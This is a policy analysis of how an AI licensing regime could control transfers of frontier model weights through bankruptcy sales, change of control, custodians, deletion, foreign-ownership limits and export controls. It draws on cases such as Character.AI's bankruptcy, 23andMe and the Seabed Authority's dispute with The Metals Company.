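Character.AI had asked to keep the bidder's backer secret because disclosure might reveal its investment strategy. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company revealed who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. An AI regulator would want to know the backer's name before beginning its review.

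A consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent officer who reports on sales of personal data, also advised the court. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the ombudsman's remit included AI-related assets. An ombudsman can't veto a sale, but the judge must consider the report.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to close them around the end of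 the month.

The states won at least one important change. Under the terms announced after the auction, the buyer does not get the accounts or data of users under 18. The announcement also describes the buyer as committed to high safety and privacy standards, but users could not enforce a commitment in a press release as they could a term in the court's order.

The exclusion covers children's data but apparently not what the models learned from it. Character.AI states in its own documentation that it trains on users' conversations (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The states had asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well, but the announcement lists the AI models among the assets sold and mentions no exception. If the sale closes on those terms, the buyer won't get the children's chats but may get weights trained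 partly on them.

### What bound the buyer of 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in Missouri in March 2025, when it held data on about 15 million customers. Unlike Character.AI, it announced at the start that any buyer would have to comply with its privacy policy. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction in May with a bid of $256 million. In June, TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won the final round with a bid of $305 million. The judge approved the sale that month over the objections of several states.

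TTAM bought substantially all of the business, including the genetic data. It promised to honour the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data and withdraw from research, and set up a privacy advisory board. It also agreed that, in any later sale or bankruptcy, it would transfer genetic data only to a recipient that adopted the same policies. An AI regulator would want a similar promise from Company B, to cover a later sale to Company C.

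Both leading bidders accepted the privacy policy, and the price still rose by $49 million between the two rounds, though one case can't show that such conditions never lower a price. The case suggests that a seller should state the conditions before bidding starts, when every bidder can allow for them, instead of leaving states to demand them two weeks before an auction.

### Early notice and money set aside

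A bankruptcy notice like the one used in nuclear licensing would reach an AI regulator too late. Character.AI held its auction 50 days after filing, less than a third of the time the NRC took to review Energy Harbor's transfer. By the time Company A files, its best security engineers may also have left.

The regulator therefore needs a warning while Company A can still pay its staff. The licence could require a notice when the company has less than six months' cash, or whenever it must warn a lender that it may break the terms of a loan. Lenders commonly insist on such warnings themselves, so they have little basis for calling this requirement unreasonable. They might still worry that news of a notice would frighten customers and start the collapse it was meant to prevent, so the regulator should keep the notice confidential.

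A warning is of little use without money to act on it. Company A could have a wind-down plan that names the people who would guard and monitor M, lists every copy, and explains how customers would move to other models. Large American banks already have to write plans for their own failure. To use invented figures, if guarding and monitoring M cost $3 million a month and an audit of the copies cost $2 million, the audit and six months of work would need a fund of $20 million. That would be small beside the cost of training a frontier model.

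The fund should be full before the regulator grants the licence, because after *NextWave* a court might treat missed payments into it as a debt and stop the regulator from revoking the licence over them. A trust with its own trustee would keep the money out of the bankruptcy estate. Its terms should exclude claims by Company A's affiliates from the start; the FCC had to add that exclusion to EchoStar's fund afterwards.

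Lenders lose little from a fund they know about before they lend. It would burden small developers more, because they would have to lock up cash they need for computing. Insurance or a bank's guarantee would cost them less up front. A guarantee from a parent company is cheaper still, but it may be worthless if the whole group fails.

### A custodian for the weights

The regulator could also appoint a custodian to take charge of M when Company A files for bankruptcy or stops meeting its security standard. The custodian might be a data centre company the regulator has already approved. It would keep M secure, let existing customers continue using it if that is safe, and hand over the weights only with the regulator's written consent.

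Software escrow is a similar practice, in which an independent agent holds a program's source code in case the supplier fails. The agent normally receives an extra copy, but it would be safer for M's custodian to take control of the machines that already hold the weights.

Creditors should mostly welcome a custodian, because theft would ruin their most valuable asset. Lenders with a claim on the weights have more to lose. Chafetz and colleagues note that when a company doesn't clearly own its AI assets, it may be unclear whether such a claim can attach. If the claim is valid, the lender could ask the court to lift the automatic stay and let it take the weights. It could also bid at the auction with the debt it is owed instead of cash.

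A licensing law could preserve the lender's financial claim without letting it hold the file. The custodian would keep M until a sale to an approved buyer, and the lender would receive the proceeds. If the lender won the auction by bidding the debt it was owed instead of cash, it would have to qualify as a holder or nominate a company that did. Banks routinely lend against assets they could never operate, including radio licences, so these limits needn't stop them from lending to AI developers.

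### Consent to a bankruptcy sale

Of the remedies, creditors are most likely to oppose requiring the regulator's consent, because it reduces the number of bidders and takes time. If M is worth $1 billion on the day of filing and loses half its value each year, it is worth about $860 million after 80 days, roughly the time that Character.AI expects to need from filing to closing. After 167 days, the length of Energy Harbor's review, it is worth about $730 million.

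The regulator can avoid most of that delay by examining bidders before the auction. Bankruptcy courts already require bidders to qualify by showing they can pay. Character.AI's timetable allowed 43 days between the filing and the bid deadline, which would be enough time for the regulator to check a data centre and a monitoring team if it began at once. The court would then open the auction only to approved bidders and name a backup bidder, as Character.AI did with Immersive Holdings.

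If the best approved bidder offers $300 million and an unapproved one offers $400 million, the creditors would say the rule cost them $100 million. But Company A couldn't have sold M to the unapproved bidder when it was solvent, and bankruptcy doesn't enlarge its rights. Creditors who lent to a licensed developer should have expected a licensed buyer. Their complaint is much stronger if the regulator approves so few companies that there is no competition, or takes months to answer. The highest bidder may also be foreign, in which case export controls matter as well as bankruptcy law.

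Consent might help some creditors by making the licence worth buying. A licence that can pass to an approved buyer has a value of its own. For example, when a mining company failed, another bought its rights to explore the seabed. If M's licence lapsed on the sale, Company B would pay less, because it would have to apply for a new one and might not get it.

### Deletion

If no suitable buyer appears, the remaining choices are to keep M under guard or delete it. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models before. Jones cites its orders against Everalbum, which built models with biometric data from a photo app, and against WW International and Kurbo, whose models used data from children under 13. The attorneys general cited the same orders in Character.AI's case. All three companies had misused data, so an AI regulator would need a separate power to delete a model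 simply because it was dangerous and no one could hold it safely.

Deleting a model wipes out the creditors' claim on it. They lose little if the model is old and anyone can download one with the same abilities. A very capable model should attract approved buyers, so deletion will rarely be necessary. The difficult case is a specialised model that could do serious harm but earns too little to pay for its protection. If it is deleted, lenders might demand compensation from the government for destroying their collateral. Their case would be weaker if the licence already provided for deletion when they made the loan.

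The wind-down plan should set a deadline, perhaps when the fund has six months of money left. If no approved buyer has signed by then, the custodian deletes the model. Without a deadline, creditors would always have a reason to wait for another bid, because they pay nothing for storage.

Bankruptcy makes it even harder to account for every copy. The engineers who made the backups may have left, and a cloud host that Company A hasn't paid may ignore its requests. The fund should pay the hosts to cooperate and pay a few engineers to stay until the work is finished. The trustee, who will remain after the company's officers have left, could then sign the certificate listing what was deleted and which copies nobody could trace.

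## How do international bodies treat a change of licence holder?

The International Seabed Authority must consent before a seabed contract passes to another company, but it has no clear power to stop someone from buying the company that holds the contract. The European Central Bank can block the purchase of a large stake in a bank. The European Union lets almost any company established in the bloc take over a medicine's authorisation.

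The International Seabed Authority is the closest model for an international AI licensor, because it contracts directly with companies and relies on its member states to supervise them. Since 2025 it has also faced the kind of dispute that such a licensor should fear most, in which a group that holds two of its contracts is asking the United States, which has not joined its treaty, for permission to mine some of the same seabed.

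### How a company gets a seabed contract

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the International Seabed Authority control over mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. A private company can apply to mine there only if it has the nationality of a member state, or if a member state or its nationals effectively control it. That state must also sponsor the company by vouching for it and supervising it under national law. The sponsoring state is not liable for damage the company causes if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures to make the company comply.

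The company then signs a contract with the Authority. The Authority had 21 contractors in February 2026, all of them exploring, because it has not finished its rules for commercial mining. In its order in *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted that a contractor "acquires no independent legal title" to the seabed's resources. All the contractor's rights come from the treaty and the contract.

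### The transfer rule

Article 20 of the convention's third annex allows a company to transfer its contract "only with the consent of the Authority". The Authority may not unreasonably withhold consent if the buyer is "in all respects a qualified applicant" and takes on all the seller's obligations. The transfer must also stay within the convention's limits on how much seabed one state's contracts can cover. Under the standard contract, the terms also bind the parties' "successors and assigns".

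This is closer to the American nuclear test than to the FCC's public-interest test, because a qualified buyer can expect approval. If it applied to model M, Company B would have to accept all five licence conditions, and the two companies could not agree between themselves to drop one.

The treaty doesn't explain how the Authority should check a buyer. The International Seabed Authority's *Report and recommendations of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2022) proposed a procedure for exploration contracts. The Commission is a group of experts that advises the Council, on which 36 member states sit. Under its proposal:

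1. The seller and buyer apply together, at least 12 months before the contract expires, and pay a fee of $67,000.
2. The buyer supplies a certificate from its sponsoring state. If the seller has a different sponsor, that state must consent to the transfer too.
3. The buyer submits three years of audited accounts, describes its experience and equipment, and explains how it could respond to an accident that seriously harmed the marine environment. It also promises in writing to accept the Authority's control.
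4. The Commission examines the request at its next available meeting, provided its members have had the papers for 30 days, and makes a recommendation.
5. If the Council approves, the Authority, the seller and the buyer sign an agreement that moves the contract.

A newly formed company can submit an estimated balance sheet instead of audited accounts. Smirks and Pangs, which was a day old when Character.AI chose its bid, would have qualified. If the new company is a subsidiary, it must also supply its parent's accounts and a statement that it will have enough money for the work.

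The proposal also adopts the Council's voting rule for new contracts, which comes from a 1994 agreement that revised the treaty's mining provisions. Once the Commission recommends approval, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its groups of states. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, approval is automatic. The rule protects a qualified buyer from states that dislike it for political reasons. But an AI licensor should not copy the automatic approval, because a deadlock would then lead to the release of weights that the council could never recover.

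### When a sponsor withdraws

Under the Authority's exploration regulations, a contractor must have a sponsor throughout its contract. A state that withdraws its sponsorship must give written notice and its reasons, and the withdrawal normally takes effect six months later. If the contractor has not found another sponsor by then, its contract ends. The old sponsor is still responsible for obligations that arose while it was the sponsor.

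The standard contract also requires a company to notify the Authority if its nationality or control changes. The company may then need a new sponsor, and it loses the contract if it can't find one. This clause gives the Authority some protection after a takeover, but does not let it vet the new owner beforehand.

Six months is a reasonable period for a company whose work requires sending a ship to the middle of the Pacific, but it would be far too long for a company holding a frontier model that no state was willing to supervise. An AI licensor would need to put the weights under a custodian as soon as the sponsor gave notice, then give the company time to find a new sponsor.

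### Tonga Offshore Mining changes owners

Tonga Offshore Mining signed an exploration contract with the Authority on 11 January 2012, with Tonga as its sponsor. The company belonged to Nautilus Minerals, which had been exploring mineral deposits off Papua New Guinea. Greenpeace's *Claiming the Commons* (2026) reports that Nautilus went bankrupt in 2019 without ever mining commercially, and that Papua New Guinea's government, which had invested in its project, was left with about A$157 million of debt.

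Tonga Offshore Mining had been one of Nautilus's most valuable assets. DSM Observer's *With TOML acquisition, DeepGreen expands its footprint across the Pacific* reported that DeepGreen Metals, a mining company, bought it in 2020 from Deep Sea Mining Finance, the firm overseeing Nautilus's restructuring. According to Ocean Mining Intel's *DeepGreen Acquires Tonga Offshore Mining Limited*, the purchase gave DeepGreen exploration rights to 74,713 square kilometres of seabed. The area holds an estimated 756 million tonnes of nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In September 2021, a listed shell company acquired all of DeepGreen's shares, and the combined business became The Metals Company (TMC), based in Vancouver.

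The company at the top of the ownership chain therefore changed at least twice, while the name on the contract stayed the same. It is unclear whether anyone asked the Authority or Tonga to consent to either change. Article 20 did not plainly require consent, because Tonga Offshore Mining never transferred its contract. Tonga had more leverage than the Authority because it could have threatened to withdraw its sponsorship.

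A later sale suggests that sponsors do sometimes review a new owner. In 2023, the Norwegian company Loke bought UK Seabed Resources, which held two exploration contracts with the Authority, from the American defence company Lockheed Martin. Loke's chairman said that it had "got the approval from the UK government", according to OE Digital's *Norway's Loke Buys UK Deep-sea Mining Firm from Lockheed*. When a sponsor reviews the buyer in this way, one state makes the decision, although the contract is with an international body.

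Tonga Offshore Mining illustrates the gap. Its contract expires on 11 January 2027, so under the 2022 proposal it is already too late to request a transfer, but TMC could still sell the whole company.

### The draft rules on change of control

The Authority's draft rules for commercial mining would partly close this gap. Draft regulation 24, which appears in *The Pew Charitable Trust's Commentary on the Revised Consolidated Text* (2025), covers any change "resulting in ownership of 50 percent or more" of the contractor. The contractor would have to tell the Authority and the sponsoring state in advance. The Commission would then determine whether the contractor could still meet its obligations and whether the sponsor was willing to continue.

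States have not agreed on how much further the rules should go. One bracketed paragraph would treat a change of control as a transfer, which would require the full consent procedure. The new parent would also have to issue a liability statement allowing the Authority to claim compensation from either the parent or the contractor for damage. An AI regulator could ask SpaceX for the same statement about xAI.

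Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. and Blue Minerals Jamaica Ltd. (2024) oppose treating a change of control as a transfer. The first two are TMC's contractors. All three contractors argue that a new owner can't cause a transfer of rights, since "the same entity remains the holder of the contractual rights". For the same reason, they think the Authority should check only whether the contractor still has enough money, not its operational ability.

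The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit that follows the negotiations, take the opposite view. They call a change in the contractor's upstream ownership "essentially, just a transfer of the Contract to a new entity in another guise". They point out that buyers in the energy industry usually purchase a holding company for reasons of tax, finance and liability. If share sales faced lighter rules, buyers could choose that route to avoid the stricter rules on transfers.

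The contractors are right about company law, but Pew has the better argument about regulation, because a new parent can change a contractor's operational ability as quickly as its finances. The draft would also require contractors to report changes in the ownership of the banks and other institutions that guarantee their environmental obligations. The contractors' objection is stronger here, because they may have no way of knowing about such changes. Pew accepts that a simpler notification rule could deal with guarantors.

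The 50 per cent line would also miss a smaller shareholder who has control in practice. Pew wants the definition to cover control through voting power or the board of directors. It also points out that the text mistakenly refers to ownership of 50 per cent or more without saying that the owner must be new.

The timing is a bigger problem. The contractor must give notice before the change, but the Commission would assess the new owner afterwards, with no deadline. By the time it did, a new owner of Company A could have copied M to its own servers.

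Draft regulation 23, the companion rule on transfers, is stricter on timing because it requires the Council's prior written consent. The Commission also can't recommend a transfer without the agreement of any lender that has registered a claim on the contract. Another bracketed clause would give the Authority a share of any profit from a "direct or indirect transfer". The Authority could therefore tax a share sale as a transfer without the power to refuse it.

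The Pew Charitable Trusts suggest that if a company makes a transfer without the Council's approval, the transfer should be void and the contract should end automatically. That penalty would deter a seabed buyer much more than it would deter Company B, because the contract is what the seabed buyer paid for, whereas Company B would still have a working model.

None of these rules is in force. The Council postponed the mining rules again at its July 2026 meeting, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

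### The Metals Company applies to the United States

On 27 March 2025, TMC announced that it would ask the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine. A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to explore and mine the seabed in international waters. Four weeks after TMC's announcement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make such mining easier (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026). TMC's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied on 29 April.

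The subsidiary that applied to NOAA has no contract with the Authority, and the two subsidiaries with contracts did not apply to NOAA. Yet Greenpeace International's *Corporate Capture of the Deep Sea* (2026) reports that the American applications overlap with areas under each contract. Greenpeace International, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, argues that the corporate group is using the Authority's contracts to keep competitors away from sites it plans to mine under American law.

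TMC also revised its agreements with the sponsoring states, with Nauru signing in May 2025 and Tonga in August. If a TMC subsidiary starts mining under an American permit, Nauru will receive extra payments rising to as much as $10 million in the fifth year. Tonga's agreement has similar terms. Both states promised not to dispute, oppose or obstruct the American applications in any forum, except to defend their own rights or reputation.

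For an AI licensor, these clauses are probably the most useful warning in this case. The system depends on Nauru and Tonga to supervise the two contractors. Both states now stand to gain if the contractors' parent mines outside the system, and both have limited their freedom to object. Supervisors with that much at stake are unlikely to investigate very hard, even though these small states may have only wanted compensation in case the group shifted its business elsewhere.

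The American process moved quickly in 2026. NOAA announced simpler permit rules on 21 January, and the next day TMC USA filed a new application that increased its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. In May, NOAA certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres, meaning it accepted the application for further review. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, complaining that NOAA had released none of the relevant documents for public review (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

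The application for the main mining area was still pending on 9 November, when TMC said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). TMC's shares rose 13 per cent that morning.

### The Authority's inquiry and TMC's lawsuits

In July 2025, the Council asked the Commission to look into contractors that might be breaking their contracts, including through "direct or indirect actions". In January 2026, the Authority's Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors, and they all replied that they knew of nothing that put them at risk of non-compliance. The Commission then picked out two for specific attention.

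On 16 March, the Secretary-General asked Tonga Offshore Mining whether it had done anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate seabed resources outside the treaty, whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights in its own contract area, and whether it had shared its exploration data with anyone outside the contract.

The question about data matters most for AI. Exploration data show where the best nodules are, and a contractor can give a sister company a copy without transferring its contract. Company A could likewise give a sister company a copy of M's weights and truthfully report that it had not transferred its licence.

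Tonga Offshore Mining did not answer the questions directly. It had already told the Authority that the Council's decision was unlawful and that the Secretary-General had no power to take on "an active supervisory or monitoring role". In April, it asked what procedure the Commission would follow and what legal basis the questions had. The Commission's chair replied that she could not answer until its members next met. On 5 June, Tonga Offshore Mining and Nauru Ocean Resources each brought a case against the Authority in the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, the first companies to do so.

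The companies asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. The judges refused in two unanimous orders on 18 July, as the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore noted, and did not bar the Authority from publishing its findings. But they found a real risk to the companies' right to a fair process. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the Authority must explain its procedure and questions well enough for Tonga Offshore Mining to give a meaningful answer, and both sides must avoid making the dispute worse. The judges have not yet ruled on the merits.

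The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the orders as important for the rule of law, saying that states and companies had invested in the expectation of predictable and fair regulation. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stressed that the orders did not prejudge the merits and that the Authority would continue to carry out its mandate.

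The wider disagreement is about whether the United States may license this mining at all. TMC's chief executive, Gerard Barron, denies that the Authority has "an exclusive mandate to regulate seabed mining activities", and has said he feared its rules would be written to keep commercial companies out. His impatience is easy to understand after more than a decade of exploration without any mining rules. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, calls any unilateral action "a violation of international law". Greenpeace International believes that TMC's two contractors have already broken their promises to accept the Authority's control and act in good faith, and wants the Authority to end their contracts or let them expire.

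Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues more narrowly that, whatever the United States may do with the minerals, customary international law obliges it to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining begins. He says that leaving the shared system does not remove a state's responsibility but "concentrates it on the licensing State". An equivalent argument for AI would be harder to make, because there is no long-established custom on how a state must guard model weights.

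The Authority has so far kept the contracts, although it may be reserving sites for a group that plans to mine without its permission. Ending them would remove its only direct hold on the group, and TMC USA could still mine under an American permit. In July the Authority extended Nauru Ocean Resources' contract, which was due to expire on the 21st (PINA, *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract*, 2026). The Secretary-General has also proposed asking the tribunal for an advisory opinion on unilateral mining. The proposal names no state, but Antsygina links it to the American move (*The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties*).

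### Buying a stake in a European bank

The ECB has the power over new owners that the Authority lacks. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, anyone who plans to acquire 10 per cent or more of a bank's shares or votes must first notify the supervisor, and must notify it again before reaching 20, 30 or 50 per cent. The rule also covers indirect holdings, such as when someone buys the bank's parent, and smaller stakes that bring significant influence over the bank's management.

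The national supervisor receives the notice and drafts a decision, and the ECB makes the final decision. The ECB considers the buyer's reputation and finances, the people who would run the bank, whether the bank could still meet its regulatory requirements, and any suspicion of money laundering. Under the directive, the supervisor can't refuse a deal on the ground that the market has no economic need for it. In March 2025, the ECB allowed the Italian bank UniCredit to raise its stake in Germany's Commerzbank to as much as 29.9 per cent, although the German government opposed a takeover.

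The supervisor has 60 working days to object, and it can pause that period to ask for information. If it doesn't object, the buyer may go ahead. If M loses half its value each year, as assumed earlier, it would lose about 15 per cent in 60 working days, so an AI licensor would want a shorter period for routine buyers.

If a buyer completes its purchase despite an objection, national law must suspend its voting rights or allow its votes to be annulled. An AI licensor could use the same sanction in a share sale, but not in a sale of the weights alone. A buyer that owned Company A but could not vote its shares would find it much harder to replace the directors or order them to hand over M.

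A buyer from outside the EU can own a European bank, but a foreign group with two or more banks in the EU and at least €40 billion of assets there must normally place those banks under a parent company in the EU. Supervisors then have one company in their jurisdiction that is responsible for the whole European business.

### Transferring an EU medicine authorisation

Many new medicines are sold in the EU under a single authorisation, which the European Commission grants on the advice of the European Medicines Agency. The company that holds it must be established in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). When Britain left the EU, British holders therefore had to transfer their authorisations to companies inside the area.

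Under a 1996 regulation, the current holder applies to the Agency for a transfer, with documents signed by both companies. These must show that the new holder has the complete, up-to-date file on the medicine, can perform all the duties of a holder, and has named someone to monitor side effects. The Agency has 30 days to give its opinion. It can object only if the documents are incomplete or the new holder is not established in the area. The Commission then amends the authorisation.

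The requirement to hand over the file would suit AI well, since Company B would need Company A's incident records to monitor M. The procedure is also attractively fast, but it can be this simple because the medicine doesn't change and other laws require a licence to manufacture it. The Agency doesn't need to ask whether the new holder might copy the product and take it abroad.

The rule on establishment also does little to restrict who owns the licence holder. American and Swiss drug companies meet it through European subsidiaries, and if someone buys the parent, the subsidiary keeps the authorisation without any transfer. Tonga Offshore Mining would have passed the same test throughout its history because it was always a Tongan company, whoever owned it.

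| | Seabed Authority | ECB | EU medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs consent | Transfer of the contract | Stakes of 10 per cent or more in a bank | Transfer of the authorisation |
| Someone buys the licensed company | No clear power to refuse; draft rules would add notice and a review | Needs consent first | No consent needed |
| Link to a member state | A member state must sponsor the contractor | The bank is in the EU; the buyer need not be | The holder must be established in the area; its parent need not be |
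| The regulator misses its deadline | Approved, under the 2022 proposal, if the Commission recommended it | Approved | No transfer until the Commission amends the authorisation |

### Choices for an international AI licensor

An AI licensor would first have to decide who must consent to a change of licence holder. If each state decided alone, a state could attract AI companies by approving buyers that others would reject. An international body that decided alone would have few inspectors and know little about local companies. The ECB's division of work seems best, with the national supervisor examining the buyer and the international body deciding.

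The seller's home state would probably demand a veto like the one in the Authority's 2022 proposal. It might have good reasons to block a sale, such as knowledge of a security problem at the buyer, but it could also use the veto to keep a valuable company at home. A duty to consult that state and answer its objections in writing would preserve most of the veto's benefit.

The licensor would also have to decide who supervises the buyer. A seabed sponsor is chosen by nationality, which makes sense because the mine belongs to no state. Weights are always in some state's territory, which may not be the buyer's. If Company B is registered in one member state and stores M in another, both states should accept their duties in writing before the handover. Company A's state should stay responsible until they do, so that M is never without a supervisor.

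Companies may look for a lenient sponsor. The tribunal's seabed judges warned in 2011 against sponsoring states "of convenience". The licensor could require states to show that they have enough qualified inspectors before they sponsor anyone. It should also see every agreement between a sponsor and a licensed company, and forbid clauses that pay the sponsor for activity outside the system or stop the sponsor from objecting.

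The hardest problem arises when a licence holder's parent company turns to a non-member state. The Authority put its questions to Tonga Offshore Mining 354 days after TMC announced its American plan, and four months later the two sides were still arguing over the procedure. The companies' complaint about fairness succeeded in part because the Authority had not made clear which procedure it was using. An AI licensor should therefore write its procedure in advance, and include a power to freeze copying of the weights immediately, followed by a prompt hearing.

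The licence would need to bind the whole group. Company A could promise that, without the licensor's consent, no affiliate would receive the weights or apply to a non-member state for permission to run M. Its parent would sign the same promise and accept liability for breaking it. A parent in a member state could then face penalties at home. TMC, for example, is based in Canada, a party to the convention, although its American subsidiary made the applications.

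Revoking the licence should come last, because Company A would still hold M and, without a possession duty, would no longer have to guard it. These measures work only while the weights are in a member state. Once a copy leaves, the licensor can still penalise the companies and people within its members' reach, but it can't inspect the building where M is running.

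## Can weights be kept from a buyer in a non-member state?

Member states can keep a frontier model's weights from a buyer in a non-member state if they act before a copy leaves. Governments already limit foreign ownership, screen foreign investment and control exports, but no single one of these measures covers every way a buyer could get the weights. Once the buyer has a copy at home, member states can't make the buyer delete it, but they can punish companies and people within their reach and refuse to supply updates or chips.

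### Five routes out

Suppose Company A still has its licence for model M in a member state. The table shows how the weights could end up outside the licensing system.

| Route | What happens | Main safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the weights | A foreign company buys a copy of M | Export controls | They must cover weights, and few do |
| Sale of the parent | A foreign company gains control of Company A | Ownership limits or investment screening | The new owner can have the weights copied later |
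| Relocation | Company A moves its head office, staff and servers abroad | Export controls and a licence condition | Company A may argue that its old regulator has lost authority over it |
| Bankruptcy auction | The highest bidder is foreign | Investment screening alongside the court case | Creditors want a quick sale |
| Withdrawal | A member state leaves the agreement while M is on its territory | Terms that the state accepted when it joined | Its government can ignore them |

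A company may also leave its licence where it is and use a sister company to deal with a non-member state, as The Metals Company did with its seabed contracts.

### The nuclear bar on foreign owners

A ban on foreign owners is the strictest of these safeguards. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to license a reactor to a company that it has reason to believe is "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners. In 2012, an NRC licensing board ruled that UniStar was ineligible to build a reactor in Maryland because the French utility EDF owned the whole company.

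Congress relaxed the ban in 2024, and the NRC's new rule took effect on 7 July 2026. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), a foreign-owned company can now obtain a reactor licence if it passes two tests:

1. Its owner is the government of one of 37 named countries, a company incorporated in one, or a citizen of one.
2. The NRC finds that granting the licence would not be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety.

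The list consists of India and 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. It excludes Turkey, which is also an OECD member, because Turkey's defence procurement agency was under American sanctions when Congress passed the law. France is listed, so EDF could now apply, but it would still have to satisfy the NRC on security.

The exceptions cover only what the law calls utilisation facilities, such as power reactors. Foreign-owned companies still can't get a licence for a production facility, such as a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. An AI agreement could similarly let buyers from friendly non-member states own most frontier models, but bar everyone outside the agreement from owning one that would greatly help someone build a biological weapon.

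An AI regulator should avoid a weakness in the first test. An owner can pass by being "incorporated in" a listed country, so an investor from elsewhere might argue that it qualifies through an Irish subsidiary. The NRC could still refuse on security grounds, but it would be safer to look at the ultimate parent from the start. Because the list is fixed, officials can't add a country in return for a favour. But a listed country whose government turns hostile also stays on the list until someone changes the law, which is why the separate security finding matters.

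### Caps on foreign shares in radio licences

Section 310 of the US Communications Act bars foreign governments from holding radio licences and limits foreign ownership of companies that hold them. For broadcasters and telephone networks, foreigners may generally own up to 20 per cent of the company that holds the licence, or up to 25 per cent of an American parent that controls it. The FCC can allow a larger stake in the parent if it finds this serves the public interest, and it usually asks security agencies for advice first. Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls T-Mobile US, one of America's three largest mobile networks, so in practice the 25 per cent cap works more as a trigger for review than as a ban.

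A cap on foreign ownership is easy to check, but it doesn't control who gets the weights. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models comes from a contract, and it would have the same right with a stake of 2 per cent instead of 27. A foreign investor could stay well below any cap and still negotiate for a full copy of M. The cap would therefore have to be combined with a rule on who may receive the weights.

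### Investment screening and the A123 auction

Screening laws let a government examine foreign purchases case by case. The United States does this through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments. CFIUS can clear a deal or negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. In 2018, Congress extended CFIUS's powers to some investments that don't give the investor control, including some in companies that work on critical technology.

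The sale of A123 Systems shows how screening works alongside a bankruptcy court. A123, a Massachusetts company that made lithium-ion batteries, had a federal grant of up to $249 million to build factories. It filed for Chapter 11 in October 2012. Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, won the auction that December with a bid of about $257 million, beating the American company Johnson Controls. The judge approved the sale within days, but Wanxiang also needed clearance from CFIUS, which came in late January 2013.

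Some members of Congress objected that a Chinese company was getting technology partly funded by American taxpayers. To make the deal easier to approve, Wanxiang left out A123's work for the US military, which an American company, Navitas Systems, bought for $2.25 million. A seller can't divide a model this way, because anyone who gets M's weights gets all of its abilities, including any military ones. A trustee could sell a foreign bidder the brand, the customers and an older model, but the regulator would have to approve or refuse the sale of M as a whole.

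Investment screening has a gap that matters more for AI than it did for batteries. CFIUS reviews investments in American businesses, and a foreign company that only pays for a copy of the weights may not have bought a business or any part of one. Microsoft made a similar argument in Britain about Inflection's staff, but lost because the staff brought a working business with them, which a copy of the weights does not. Export controls are therefore needed to stop the sale of a copy.

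### The American export rule for weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first American export control aimed at weights. According to Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export Control* (2025), the rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted weights that anyone could download, and any model less powerful than the best downloadable one. As downloadable models improved, the least powerful controlled models would therefore have become exempt.

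Exporting controlled weights to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 close allies and partners, if they stored the weights securely. For other buyers, officials would have started from a presumption of refusal. Unlike under the nuclear rule, they would have considered where the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered as well as the buyer itself, so a Dublin company with a parent in Dubai could have expected to be refused.

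The rule never had any practical effect on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still law, although the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the announcement as a rescission. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule had not been rescinded. It also found that the policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

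BIS formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore had an export control on frontier weights in its regulations for 22 months without enforcing it, and now has no general control on them.

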